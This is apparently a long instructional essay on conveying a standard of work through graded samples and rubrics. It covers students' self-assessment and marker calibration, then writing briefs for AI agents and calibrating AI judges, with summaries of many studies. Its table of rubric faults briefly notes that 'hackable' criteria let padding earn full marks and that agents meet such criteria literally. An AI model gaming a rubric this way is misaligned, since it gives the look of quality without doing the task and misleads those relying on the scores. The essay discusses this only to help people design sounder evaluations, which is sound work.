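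Checking the finished draft may work better than warning students beforehand, because they don't have to keep the sample out of their minds while they write. The teacher could ask them to underline anything in their draft that also appears in a sample and write beside it what the note would lose without it. "The councillor would have to hunt for the recommendation" is a good reason to keep something, but "both samples had it" isn't. Nobody seems to have tested this exercise.

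Students also notice what earns marks. Hamilton proposes that the marking criteria refer openly to the model, so that students may follow its structure, and that teachers give higher marks to work that goes beyond the model in effective and appropriate ways. He reports no trial of the idea, but it would remove the confusion he describes, where students get conflicting advice about how much they may imitate.

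However, giving marks for being different would be a mistake, because a student could earn them with an impractical idea such as a cable car. Hamilton's condition that the departure must be effective avoids this, but the teacher is then rewarding quality, which the other criteria should already cover. It is safer to promise that no note will lose marks for reaching a different answer from the samples, or for questioning the choice the city has offered. The teacher has to keep that promise when marking, because next year's class would soon hear about a low mark for the note on the hospital entrance.

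## Checking whether the standard has been understood

A student can hand in a Route 27 note that borrows nothing from the samples and still not know why the samples earned their marks. A teacher can find out what the student has learned with three tests:

- *Recognition.* The student marks notes they have never seen, and the teacher compares the marks with those that colleagues agreed on.
- *Same task.* The student writes a better Route 27 note than they would have written without the samples.
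- *New task.* Some weeks later, with no samples to consult, the student writes a better note on another subject, such as closing a branch library.

A student can pass one test and fail another, and can pass the same-task test by borrowing a sample's structure. Sadler considered the goal of many courses to be moving students from feedback, where someone else judges their work, to self-monitoring, where they judge it themselves. The new-task test comes closest to that goal.

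### Why a survey is no substitute

It is easier to ask students whether the samples helped. In *The road to self-assessment*, Yucel, Bird and colleagues describe a programme for first-year biology students in Melbourne. The students marked two laboratory reports, whose real marks were 94% and 72.5%, and compared their marks in groups. Their laboratory teachers then led a discussion and explained the real marks. In a survey of the 2011 class, 96% of the 322 students who answered said the exercise had helped them understand what a report required.

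Marks had fallen when the programme began a year earlier. That class averaged 69% on the first report and 71% on the second, while the previous class, which had similar school results, averaged 73% on both. Yucel and colleagues suggest that the new deadline was too close to the exams, and that the markers, who had also been trained, expected more. Neither the lower marks nor the 96% therefore shows whether the exercise worked.

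A survey can't detect a misunderstanding that students don't know they have. A student who thinks an excellent assignment deserves a C, as many at Oxford Brookes did, may feel clear about the standard. People's opinions of their own learning also depend on their mood and interest. *A meta-analytical review of the effects of self-assessment and peer-assessment interventions* (Yan, Lao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which self-assessment was more strongly associated with motivation (0.59) than with learning (0.34).

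### Marking five unseen notes

Suppose colleagues have agreed on marks of 8, 14, 17, 22 and 27 out of 30 for five notes, and three students mark the notes without knowing this:

| Student | 8-mark note | 14-mark note | 17-mark note | 22-mark note | 27-mark note | Average error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 23 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| Beth | 10 | 16 | 19 | 25 | 29 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
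| Chloe | 9 | 18 | 15 | 20 | 25 | −0.2 | 2.2 |

Amir's errors are +4, +1, +1, −1 and −4. They add up to +1, so his average error is +0.2. The average error shows whether a student is generous or harsh overall, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a student who gave every note 18 would have an average error of only +0.4. The average absolute error ignores the signs, so Amir's is 11 divided by 5, or 2.2.

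Amir puts the notes in the right order, but he marks the best ones too low and the weakest ones too high. The agreed marks span 19 points, and his span 11. His marks still correlate with the agreed ones at 0.99, because a correlation measures whether two sets of marks rise and fall together, not whether they match.

All three students have the same absolute error, but they need different practice:

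- Amir doesn't need more ranking exercises. The teacher could give him a 23-mark note and a 27-mark note and ask what earns the extra four marks, then do the same with notes worth 8 and 12. If he was avoiding extreme marks to be safe, he also needs to hear that markers use the whole scale.
- Beth needs to lower her marks by about two. The teacher could ask her to mark each criterion separately, to find out where she is generous.
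- Chloe has the 14-mark and 17-mark notes in the wrong order. She should compare them side by side and underline the sentence that decided it for her. She may be rewarding elegant language over good use of the evidence.

Five notes are too few to measure a student precisely, so the teacher should act on a pattern rather than a single odd mark. It also helps to have a colleague who took no part in agreeing the marks grade the same notes. If the colleague is also usually about two marks out, the student's error of 2.2 is not a concern in itself, but being four marks out at both ends still is.

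### How closely students' marks match their teachers'

Researchers have mostly asked students to mark their own work. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pools 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and reports an average correlation of 0.47 between people's assessments of their own language ability and their performance.

Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment*, asked 112 psychology students in Madrid to score their own essays out of 10, without a rubric. The students' average was 6.7 and the instructor's was 7.0, which looks like close agreement. But the correlation was only 0.25, and the students' errors depended heavily on how good their essays were:

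| Instructor's score | Students | Average error in the student's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | 44 | +1.2 |
| 6 to 7.9 | 38 | −0.8 |
| 8 or above | 30 | −2.0 |

The pattern of weak students overrating their essays and strong students underrating theirs is partly arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that weak students are overconfident and strong ones modest. The same pattern would appear if students gave themselves much the same score whatever they had written, and these students roughly did. The published averages and correlation imply that a student whose essay earned 5 gave it about 6.4, while one whose essay earned 9 gave it about 7.0. Amir's scores are also bunched together, but much less than these students' scores were.

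Students' self-scores also reflect how they feel about themselves. When the researchers asked why students' scores differed from the teacher's, 44 students mentioned a pessimistic view of their own work. One said she preferred the teacher's score to be higher than hers. She may have understood the standard, so a low self-score is poor evidence that a student has misunderstood it.

Using someone else's work avoids this problem, and students seem to judge it more accurately. *Peer assessment in the digital age* (2016), a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.63 between students' ratings of classmates' work and teachers' ratings. Agreement was better when students had helped develop the criteria and when they wrote comments as well as scores, which suggests asking for a reason with every mark in the recognition test.

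### Whether practice on samples closes the gap

The largest study described here of practice on samples is in *Calibrating Assessment Literacy Through Benchmarking Tasks*, by Knight, Leigh and colleagues. About 2,000 first-year life science students in Sydney, in four successive classes, marked the writing and referencing in parts of three old reports of different quality. A week later they saw the instructor's marks and comments beside their own and discussed the differences in class. In week 9 they submitted their own reports and marked those too.

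On average, students who did the exercise later marked their own reports about 1 point lower than the tutors did, while the 129 who skipped it marked theirs about 8 points lower. The article's own formula gives an effect size of about 0.3 for this difference, not the 0.62 it reports. Students chose whether to skip the exercise, so self-selection may explain some of the difference.

Knight and colleagues also expected students who marked the samples accurately to write better reports. They found no such relationship (a correlation of 0.03), and only a weak one between students' errors on the samples and their errors on their own reports (0.10). They point out that if the feedback corrected students' judgement, accuracy before the feedback shouldn't predict later marks.

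Another possible explanation is the way they measured accuracy. They averaged each student's errors in a way that let overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so Amir would count as almost perfectly accurate and Beth as inaccurate. The correlation of 0.03 therefore shows that harsh markers wrote no better or worse reports than generous ones, but not whether students with small absolute errors wrote better reports. The researchers also calculated how much each student's errors varied, which would separate Beth (0.4) from Amir (2.6) and Chloe (2.4), but they did not compare this figure with students' grades.

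Knight and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and others in which students who had practised on samples wrote better reviews of their classmates' work. Practising first worked better than mixing the practice in with the real reviewing.

In a longer study, *Does student engagement in self-assessment calibrate their judgement over time?* (2013), Boud, Lawson and Thompson found that students' marks for their own work moved closer to their tutors' marks, though weaker students improved little. Their larger follow-up, *The calibration of student judgement through self-assessment* (2015), found that disruptive patterns of assessment within a sequence of courses could reduce this convergence. For example, a student who writes a briefing note, then makes a poster, then sits an exam may have to learn a new standard each time. In both studies, students volunteered to take part and practised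 on their own work, not on graded samples.

### Calibrating the markers

The recognition test is only as good as the agreed marks, so markers need calibration as well as students. Calibration means bringing a judge's grades into line with agreed grades through practice on samples. Sadler argued for it in a 2013 article, *Assuring academic achievement standards: from moderation to calibration*. In moderation, colleagues check a batch of marks, adjust them if necessary, and repeat the process for the next batch. Calibration is meant to train markers to give the grade that similarly calibrated colleagues would give, without consulting them every time.

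Advance HE (2019), a British organisation that supports university teaching, argued that the country's quality rules provide written standards but not the discussion, exemplars and networks needed to understand them. The main calibration method it describes is social moderation, in which markers discuss examples of student work using published standards. The University of Greater Manchester's *Standardisation And Calibration* advises markers to repeat the exercise with further pieces, because discussing the earlier ones is likely to change their first judgements.

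Repeating the exercise also shows whether it worked. Suppose three teachers give a bus note marks of 15, 21 and 24, then agree on 21 after discussing it. If they mark a new note separately and give it 16, 17 and 18, they probably now share a standard. If they give it 13, 18 and 24, they agreed only about the first note, perhaps because the most senior teacher persuaded the others.

Accounting lecturers in Australia have tried calibrating their marking. *Does calibration reduce variability in the assessment of accounting learning outcomes?* (2016) reports an experiment in which markers discussed samples of students' work in workshops. Their assessments of students' application skills and judgement became less varied, and the markers grew more confident. In *Social moderation, assessment and assuring standards for accounting graduates* (2014), Watty, Freeman and colleagues asked 30 participants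 about three rounds of calibration, and the participants felt that it helped them reach a shared understanding. Like a student survey, the 2014 study recorded only opinions, while the 2016 experiment measured whether markers agreed.

The biology programme in Melbourne trained its markers as well as its students. Yucel and colleagues report that the markers' grades moved significantly closer to an expert's. This is good evidence that the markers were calibrated to one person's standard, so it matters whether that standard is right. Sadler noted that judges can agree with one another and still be wrong.

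### Better work on the same task

The experiments on rubrics and exemplars described earlier are the best evidence for the same-task test, because the researchers decided which students got which materials. The studies in which students practised marking samples are weaker evidence. The Sydney students who did the exercise averaged 74.1% on their reports, and those who skipped it averaged 68.2%. But the first group chose to do the exercise, and the course allowed only them to resubmit their reports for a higher grade. If the averages include resubmissions, some of the gap is not due to learning.

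Knight and colleagues also report in *Feed-forward assessment, exemplars and peer marking* that whether students were in the year that marked samples accounted for 7% of the variation in final marks. If the two classes were about the same size, that is a large gap, a little over half a standard deviation. But the comparison is again between two different years' students.

### Better work on a later task

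Few studies test students on a new task. Among the weaker German pupils, those who had received a rubric and exemplar wrote better first essays on their next topic. The Oxford Brookes volunteers were still ahead a year later, though they may have been keener to begin with. In Melbourne, the second report covered a different investigation from the first. After the programme began, 64% of students improved from the first report to the second, compared with 54% the year before. However, the new class had scored lower on the first report, and its second reports still averaged two points less than those of the previous class.

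In each of these studies, the later task was also the same kind of writing or had similar criteria, so the studies don't show whether a student who has learned to weigh objections in a briefing note would weigh them in a dissertation. Research on self-assessment and peer assessment has a similar gap. Yan and colleagues pooled 75 studies and found benefits for students' learning strategies, motivation and confidence, but they say lasting gains in learning remain a theoretical prediction, because their review covers effects measured at a single point in time.

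A teacher can run a modest version of all three tests within a term. Students write a short note on a simple topic before they see any samples, then work on Route 27 with the samples. In the next class they mark two or three unseen bus notes. About six weeks later they write the library note without samples, and a colleague marks all the notes without knowing who wrote them. The combination of results suggests what to teach next:

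| Marks unseen notes accurately | Improves on Route 27 | Improves on the library note | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Knows the standard but can't reach it | Practise rewriting weak paragraphs, with help |
| No | Yes | No | Borrowed from the samples | Mark and discuss samples before writing again |
| Yes | Yes | No | Learned what works for the bus file | Practise on a different subject |
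| No | Yes | Yes | Writes well but can't judge reliably | Mark more samples, giving reasons |

The explanations are guesses about individual students, and a student who was just tired that afternoon could produce the pattern in any of these rows. The teacher should look at the student's drafts and ask about them before deciding. The library topic may also be easier or harder than the bus route, so the teacher should compare each student's change with the class's average change.

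## Telling an AI agent what standard its work must meet

A student who writes the library note without samples can rely on what they learned from the bus exercise. An AI agent can't, because reading a prompt doesn't change a language model. An agent that wrote about Route 27 on Monday starts Tuesday's library note without Monday's samples unless somebody saved them and adds them to the new prompt.

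Suppose the city has twelve bus routes to review and delegates the briefing notes to an agent. The agent needs a brief, the part of its prompt that sets the task and explains how good the work has to be. Much of the advice for students no longer applies, because nobody has to worry that an excellent sample will discourage the writer, or choose between improving marks now and developing judgement over time. The brief only has to convey the standard for the current note, but it has to do that again for every note.

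Like students, AI agents can copy features of a sample that have nothing to do with its mark. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared agents given nothing extra, records of earlier work, or skills, which are short instruction documents distilled from experience. The agents succeeded on 59.1% of tasks with nothing extra, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with the skills. The paper's explanation is that the records include failed attempts and details specific to one task. The gaps are only a few points, so the ranking could easily change in another experiment.

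A description drawn from samples can turn a feature they happen to share into a rule. In *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026), a model described a researcher's style from four impersonal abstracts. Its description included an instruction to avoid personal pronouns, though the same researcher had written "we propose" in another abstract.

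### Descriptions, samples or both

Lipnevich's team compared giving students a rubric, samples or both. Other researchers have run much the same comparison on models, mostly with writing style, because a person's earlier writing provides ready samples. According to *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), Gao and others found in 2024 that a model's texts needed the least editing when the model combined relevant examples with a separately inferred description of the person's preferences.

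Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested four models: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The models wrote emails and article summaries for nine imaginary users. Each user had a hidden list of preferences, such as writing in the style of a tweet or being sharply critical, and GPT-4o wrote the user's samples by following the list. A model then judged how well each new text matched the preferences, from −2 (clearly contradicts them) to +2 (clearly shows them):

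| What the writing model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The task only | −1.00 |
| A description that a model inferred from the samples | 1.07 |
| The samples | 1.37 |
| The samples and the inferred description | 1.49 |
| The user's true list of preferences | 1.83 |

The true list did best by a wide margin, but the experiment favoured it because these users' standards began as lists. A list could therefore capture them completely, which Sadler thought impossible for anything like weighing evidence. The 1.83 shows that models follow a complete description well, but not that anyone can write one for a briefing note. When the description had to come from the samples, the samples alone worked better than the description alone, and using both worked slightly better still. Sixteen people compared the texts and preferred those written with both to those written with samples alone 69.4% of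 the time.

With GPT-4o, the strongest of the four models, the inferred description (1.35) caught up with the samples (1.32). Samples better conveyed overall form, such as the style of a tweet, while descriptions better conveyed tone.

Patel and colleagues used real people's writing and three newer models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. The models wrote research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts in the style of particular people, 8,834 texts for each method, and usually saw four of the person's earlier texts. The researchers measured how much wording each result shared with what the person had really written, and GPT-5.4-nano rated its style against that text from 1 to 5. These are averages over the nine combinations of model and task, calculated from the published scores:

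| What the model received | Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | Style rating |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.148 | 2.25 |
| Samples, with a one-line instruction to follow their patterns | 0.174 | 2.46 |
| Samples, with an instruction to identify the style, draft and check | 0.189 | 2.64 |
| A description that the model extracted from the samples, without the samples | 0.171 | 2.66 |
| Samples and description, with two revisions | 0.191 | 2.67 |

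Patel and colleagues conclude that the description can't replace the samples, because writing from it alone scored lower on all 27 comparisons of shared wording, both against the full method and against the samples with the longer instruction. In the style ratings, though, the description alone did as well as anything else. Samples raise the shared-wording score because they supply words and facts that the same person is likely to use again. A briefing note doesn't have to share wording with another text, so the style ratings come closer to measuring what the city wants, although a small model produced them.

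A poor description can be worth nothing. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on good texts, in some versions with a rubric attached to each request. Another model scored the results on 1,000 writing tasks:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Good texts, no rubrics | 0.725 |
| Good texts, with rubrics that a model wrote in one go | 0.719 |
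| Good texts, with rubrics that a model built in stages | 0.816 |

The model built each rubric in stages. It generated 15 to 20 criteria for a request, merged them into 5 to 8, and then described what each band of scores looks like on the page. The researchers also used the rubrics to choose training texts, so the better rubrics may have helped by selecting better texts as well as by telling the writer what to do. After further training, the version with staged rubrics scored 0.708 with four human experts, against 0.546 for the untrained model. The experts did not score the version with one-step rubrics.

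### Nine faults in written criteria

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, catalogued how rubrics for AI systems go wrong. Experts criticised 85 rubrics in four rounds, with a model helping to group the first round of complaints, until new rubrics stopped turning up new faults. The examples here apply their nine faults to the briefing note:

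| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing says what a word of praise requires | "The note is thorough" |
| Ungrounded verification | The marker must check a fact without an answer, a source or a method | "The savings are correct", with no file to check them against |
| Non-atomic | One item bundles several requirements, with no partial credit | "Accurate, balanced and clear", all or nothing |
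| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | Nothing about the two-page limit |
| Rigid | An item is narrower than the task | "Keeps the two earliest buses" |
| Redundant | Two items reward the same thing | One for plain language and one for being easy to read |
| Hackable | Padding earns full marks | "Lists at least five objections" |
| Misaligned | An item rewards something nobody asked for | "Includes a history of the city's buses" |
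| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh essential ones | 10 marks for layout and 2 for the recommendation |

To test whether it is possible to tell the faults apart, the researchers took 60 expert-written rubrics for agent tasks. Half came from GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, and half from Terminal-Bench, where agents type commands into a computer. The researchers deliberately introduced the first eight faults in the table into these rubrics, producing 720 faulty copies. For each copy they calculated 17 measures, such as how many criteria a panel considered essential. A simple statistical model identified the fault from the change in these measures 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

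Claude Opus 4.8 had to name the fault from the task and the rubric, and it was right 56.7% of the time. It judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics to be sound, and it missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. A model asked to review a brief will therefore probably list faults whether or not the brief has any. The statistical model isn't a practical substitute because it compared each damaged rubric with its clean original, which someone writing a new brief doesn't have.

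The ninth fault concerns the criteria's weights. In 10 of the 48 expert rubrics that the researchers could score, the criteria with more marks tended to be the ones a panel considered less essential. The panel was five expert characters that GPT-5.5 generated for each task, so this shows only that the model disagreed with the human experts, who may have been right.

A related measure is the share of the marks that a piece of work can keep after completely failing one essential criterion. Once the writer has decided what is essential, this measure needs less trust in the panel. In the expert rubrics, it averaged 95% for the essential criterion whose failure loses the fewest marks. A briefing note that ignores all the evidence against its recommendation can still keep 24 of its 30 marks, or 80%, and earn a merit. The brief can prevent this by setting a minimum for the essential criteria, as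 in Sadler's conjunctive rule.

Aich and colleagues did not measure whether these faults in a brief make an agent write worse. Some of the damage is easy to predict, since an agent told to list five objections will list five, but the rest is inferred.

Missing criteria are the hardest fault to notice when rereading a rubric. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that criteria written from the request alone tend to become generic. They had a model compare two strong answers to find what set the best work apart, but they tested the resulting criteria in training models, not in briefs. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, an expert did each task, compared the result with an AI agent's attempt, and then wrote the rubric. Bankers who criticised the same work pointed out vastly different flaws, so the city should ask more than one transport officer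 what was wrong with the agent's first attempt.

### Step 1: write the sharp requirements as checks (tested on models)

This step has the strongest evidence. *Pixels or Code?* (2026) tested agents on 316 tasks that involved editing visual documents. One task asked the agent to change the minimum order on a sales dashboard from $50 to $40. At the lower minimum, orders of $43 and $45 no longer count as risky, so the revenue at risk falls from $126.50 to $38.50. When the instructions spelled out such follow-on changes, the score for making them rose from 0.55 to 0.87, and the visual quality of the result stayed the same.

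The student whose note promised two different savings made the same kind of mistake. A brief can prevent it with one sentence.

In *CodeSpec* (2026), agents adding features to software passed 70.7% of the tests when they had checks that a computer could run, and 62.6% when they didn't. They finished 9 tasks completely with the checks and 7 without them, a difference that could be chance.

There is also a case for saying less. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), which offers practitioners' advice and not an experiment, recommends stating the end result briefly and leaving the method to the agent. The two positions are compatible if the checks describe the finished note and leave out the steps for writing it. The checks already listed for students, from the two-page limit to the abbreviations, do this, and the city can copy them into the brief. It should add two about figures:

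> Any figure that isn't in the file comes with the calculation that produced it. If the advice changes a figure, the new one appears everywhere that figure is used.

### Step 2: add two to four graded samples on different subjects (samples tested on models, grades inferred from students)

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether the samples should be close to the task. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, a person's most relevant texts scored higher than randomly chosen ones in all 27 comparisons of shared wording. But in *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), choosing samples on a similar topic made the model's output harder to attribute to the person whose style it was imitating. The two experiments measured different things. Texts on a related topic would share more words anyway, while a varied set seems to show better what stays constant in someone's writing. The second result is more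 relevant here because a graded sample has to show what stays constant in good notes.

Samples on other subjects can also show an agent what form its work should take. In *RubricRAG* (2026), Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics closer to human-written ones after seeing examples, even randomly chosen ones, apparently because the examples showed the expected format and level of detail. Closely related examples helped more.

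A few samples are probably enough, since adding more changed the style measures in *Catch Me If You Can?* very little. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) found a small but consistent effect from adding a worked example to agents' skill documents. It suggests that an example can make instructions concrete but can also commit the agent to an approach that doesn't suit its task.

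None of these experiments gave a model samples at several grades, so the case for including a weaker one comes from students. Charney and Carlson's students used facts from weak samples even when they could see the grades, which is a reason to outnumber the weak samples with good ones. For Route 27, the city could use three notes on other subjects, so that the agent has to find its own advice:

- A 27-mark note advises closing a branch library, and changes the plan to meet the main objection.
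- A 27-mark note advises shorter opening hours at a swimming pool, and explains why the main objection doesn't outweigh the saving.
- A 17-mark note advises giving every home a second recycling bin. It lists objections and ignores them.

### Step 3: annotate the reason for each grade (inferred from students)

The closest test on models is an experiment by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, in which samples with a description worked better than samples alone. But the descriptions covered a user's general preferences and didn't explain why a particular text deserved a particular grade. Even in studies of students, nobody has separated the effect of comments on graded samples from the effect of the samples themselves.

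The argument for annotating is at least as strong for an agent, because no class discussion follows in which a teacher could correct a wrong reading. The comment on the recycling note might be:

> This note scores 17. It reports that people in tower blocks have nowhere to keep a second bin, then recommends second bins for every home. It also promises to "keep the matter under review", which doesn't change the advice. To earn 21, the writer would have to exempt the tower blocks or explain how their residents could manage a second bin.

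### Step 4: name the incidental features (inferred from students)

The builders of *Rubricon* (2026), a system in which a model writes rubrics, included a warning of this kind in their prompts. Where they supply an expert's method, they describe it as one example of good work and add that other good methods should still pass. The city could write something similar:

> The samples show how good a note has to be, and are not patterns to follow. The two best notes both have four paragraphs, quote a resident and recommend something that would save the city money, but none of this earned them marks. A note may recommend any course of action that the file supports, including one the city has not asked about.

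Warning a model not to copy may not achieve much. Patel and colleagues had a model revise its draft with the person's real text in view and told it not to copy phrases from that text. With DeepSeek, 57% of the revised abstracts contained an eight-word run from the real text that appeared in neither the task nor the samples, compared with 13% when the real text was not in view. Students who were told to make their alien creatures different from the examples did no better.

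It is therefore safer to check the finished note as well. Patel and colleagues warn that generated text can repeat sentences from earlier documents and include invented numbers. A short program can search the note for runs of eight words that also occur in a sample, and a person should check the figures.

### Step 5: have the agent draft first and compare afterwards (tested on models, with mixed results)

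In Patel and colleagues' full method, the model wrote a draft from the samples, then revised it twice against the extracted description. It scored its own text between revisions so that the second revision would fix the weakest aspects and leave the good ones alone. For Grok and GPT, the revised text shared more wording with the person's own writing in 13 of 18 comparisons, by at most 0.015. For DeepSeek, it shared less in 8 of 9, by at most 0.010. The clearest gain was in formatting. For example, revision corrected DeepSeek's first draft of a review, which had broken the reviewer's usual layout.

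Revising against a rubric produced larger gains. Zhao and colleagues gave several models rubrics as feedback on texts the models had already written. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 for its ordinary answers, 0.838 after revising with rubrics written by people, and 0.864 after revising with rubrics from a small model trained to write them. The published comparison doesn't include revision without a rubric, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

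In both experiments the revision came after the draft, but no experiment here kept the samples back until the draft existed, which is the advice for students. An agent's draft can't borrow from samples that aren't yet in the prompt, so the idea is worth trying. The city would first give the agent the file, the criteria and the checks. When the draft is ready, it would add the annotated samples with an instruction like this:

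> For each criterion, quote the most important sentence in the draft and name the sample whose level it matches. Rewrite only the parts that fall below the 27-mark notes.

The last sentence follows from the DeepSeek result. The researchers' explanation is that DeepSeek's drafts were already good, so rewriting them removed more good wording than it added.

### Step 6: test the brief on an unseen case (inferred from students)

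For an agent, a new task shows whether the brief conveys the standard or merely happens to suit Route 27.

The city can start testing its brief without running the agent. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts graded their own ideal answers against each rubric as they wrote it. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, checked its rubrics on 30 tasks. People made two to four attempts at each task, some more complete than others, and the researchers checked whether the rubrics scored them as expected. The city can use the student notes it has already graded in the same way. If the brief requires a choice between minibuses and the existing bus, the note about the moved hospital entrance will wrongly fail, so the brief needs rewriting.

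The agent should then write about a different route, preferably one whose file contains a decisive fact unlike any in the samples. Suppose Route 14 lost its passengers when a school moved. With a good brief, the agent's notes should mention the school, but if the agent has learned a formula from the brief, it will propose another compromise over early buses.

*Writing Like the Best* (2025) rates a text from 1 to 5 for how well it imitates the sample, and again for how well it adapts to the new topic. It then combines the two ratings in the manner of an F1 score, which stays low unless both are high. With the usual formula, twice the product divided by the sum, a text that scores 5 for imitation and 1 for adaptation gets 10/6, or about 1.7, while an ordinary average would give it 3.

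One note proves little, because the same brief produces different notes on different runs. The city can run the brief repeatedly with the samples and without them, then count how many notes in each set mention the school, as the teacher did with two classes. If seven out of ten notes mention it with the samples and four out of ten without them, the gap of 30 percentage points has a margin of error of about 42 points. With 50 notes for each version, the margin falls to about 19 points. Checking 100 notes for one fact, at two minutes each, takes more than three hours, so the city should do this only for the parts of the brief it doubts most.

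The person who checks the notes also needs to see a finished example. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) examined six skill documents for detecting suspicious network traffic, and only one contained a sample of the expected output. That document made it easier for a reader to work out a first check, although the study doesn't show that its skill worked better than the others.

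The city can reuse the tested brief for the other routes. It should retest the brief whenever it switches models, because the revisions that helped Grok and GPT made DeepSeek's texts slightly worse on the same measure.

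## Using graded samples to calibrate an AI judge

The city's staff can read twelve finished notes themselves, but comparing two versions of the brief requires about 100. At ten minutes each, a person would need almost 17 hours to mark those in full. An AI judge could do it in about an hour. But the city would then adopt whichever brief the judge scores higher, so the judge needs to be at least as well calibrated to the standard as the agent is.

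One way to convey the standard is a rubric. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) gave models the official rubric and an Estonian pupil's essay, and asked for a score on one rubric category at a time. Another way is a reference answer, such as an exam board's official solution, for the judge to compare with the work. The prompt can also include graded samples. A model can't learn from practice as a marker does, so calibrating an AI judge means adjusting its prompt until its marks match the agreed ones.

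### Taking a rubric apart

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested what a judge needs to see. The test used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams: ten short answers, ten essays and four drawings, which the models described in words. Six model configurations (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) answered every question. The same six configurations then graded these six answer sheets, an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers three times each, producing 3,456 grades.

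Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges for 0.2%. Larger and more expensive models gave nearly the same scores. Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and had the judges grade the answers again. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. An ICC of 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference.

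The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer but without the criteria and levels, so removing them made no measurable difference. When Lin also removed the official answer, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks. More reasoning effort, which had hardly mattered before, now helped the judges stay closer to their original grades.

No person marked these answers, so the figures show only that the judges agreed with one another. However, the judges gave the empty sheet zero every time and the official answers 99% on average, which rules out gross errors.

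### Work with no single right answer

Three of the 12 questions were essays for which the exam board publishes no official answer. Removing the criteria left the judge with nothing to grade them against, so the finding about official answers comes from the other nine questions. That finding doesn't justify dropping the city's rubric and giving the judge one excellent note instead.

The essays gave no useful evidence either way. The judges' scores for the six configurations' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance at all. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and Lin notes that only human markers could settle which.

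An incorrect reference answer can also mislead a judge. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The average of the five models' marks was off by 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct solution, and 31.6% with a solution containing a deliberate mistake. All five models gave zero to some fully correct answers because those answers didn't match the false solution.

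Even the correct solution made one kind of error more common. The cases where every model gave full marks to an answer that people had marked as worthless fell from 13 to 2, but the cases where every model gave zero to a fully correct answer rose from 9 to 12. Some of those correct answers were rounded or worded differently.

A briefing note can be right in many more ways than a physics answer. None of these studies tested briefing notes, but a judge that saw only the minibus note could assume that a good note must make the same recommendation, as students might. So the city should give the judge good samples that reach different conclusions.

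### A rubric and an answer added together

Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 real student answers, which were short Linux commands for tasks such as finding or copying files. Each model marked the answers with a minimal prompt and with a longer one that included the instructors' rubric. The longer prompt brought all four models' marks closer to the instructors' average, raising the intraclass correlation (ICC) from between 0.78 and 0.83 to between 0.84 and 0.89. The instructors' agreement with one another was 0.949, though the researchers calculated that figure slightly differently.

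They credit the rubric for the gain, but by their own description the longer prompt added both the rubric and a reference answer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The printed prompts make this less clear, because both versions contain a line for the correct answer. If the printed prompts are accurate, the rubric alone produced the gain, which would be evidence against Lin's result. This rubric listed alternative correct commands and the deductions for common mistakes, which a single official answer leaves out.

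### Turning criteria into programs

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, propose replacing the AI judge with code. A model reads each written criterion once and writes a short Python program for it, which then scores every text without a model. A program can include conditions that a list of criteria can't express. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can reward advice that suggests other drugs and penalise advice to take amoxicillin without a warning.

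Three models each wrote programs in three ways, which made nine sets for each of three collections of texts. The researchers measured how often the scores favoured the better of two texts, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Texts | Written criteria, applied by a model (Qwen3-30B) | Best set of programs | Average of the nine sets | GPT-5.5 without a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 52% | 53% | 48% | 64% |
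| Arguments | 76% | 91% | 80% | 90% |
| Answers to general requests | 62% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

(The averages are calculated from the published scores.)

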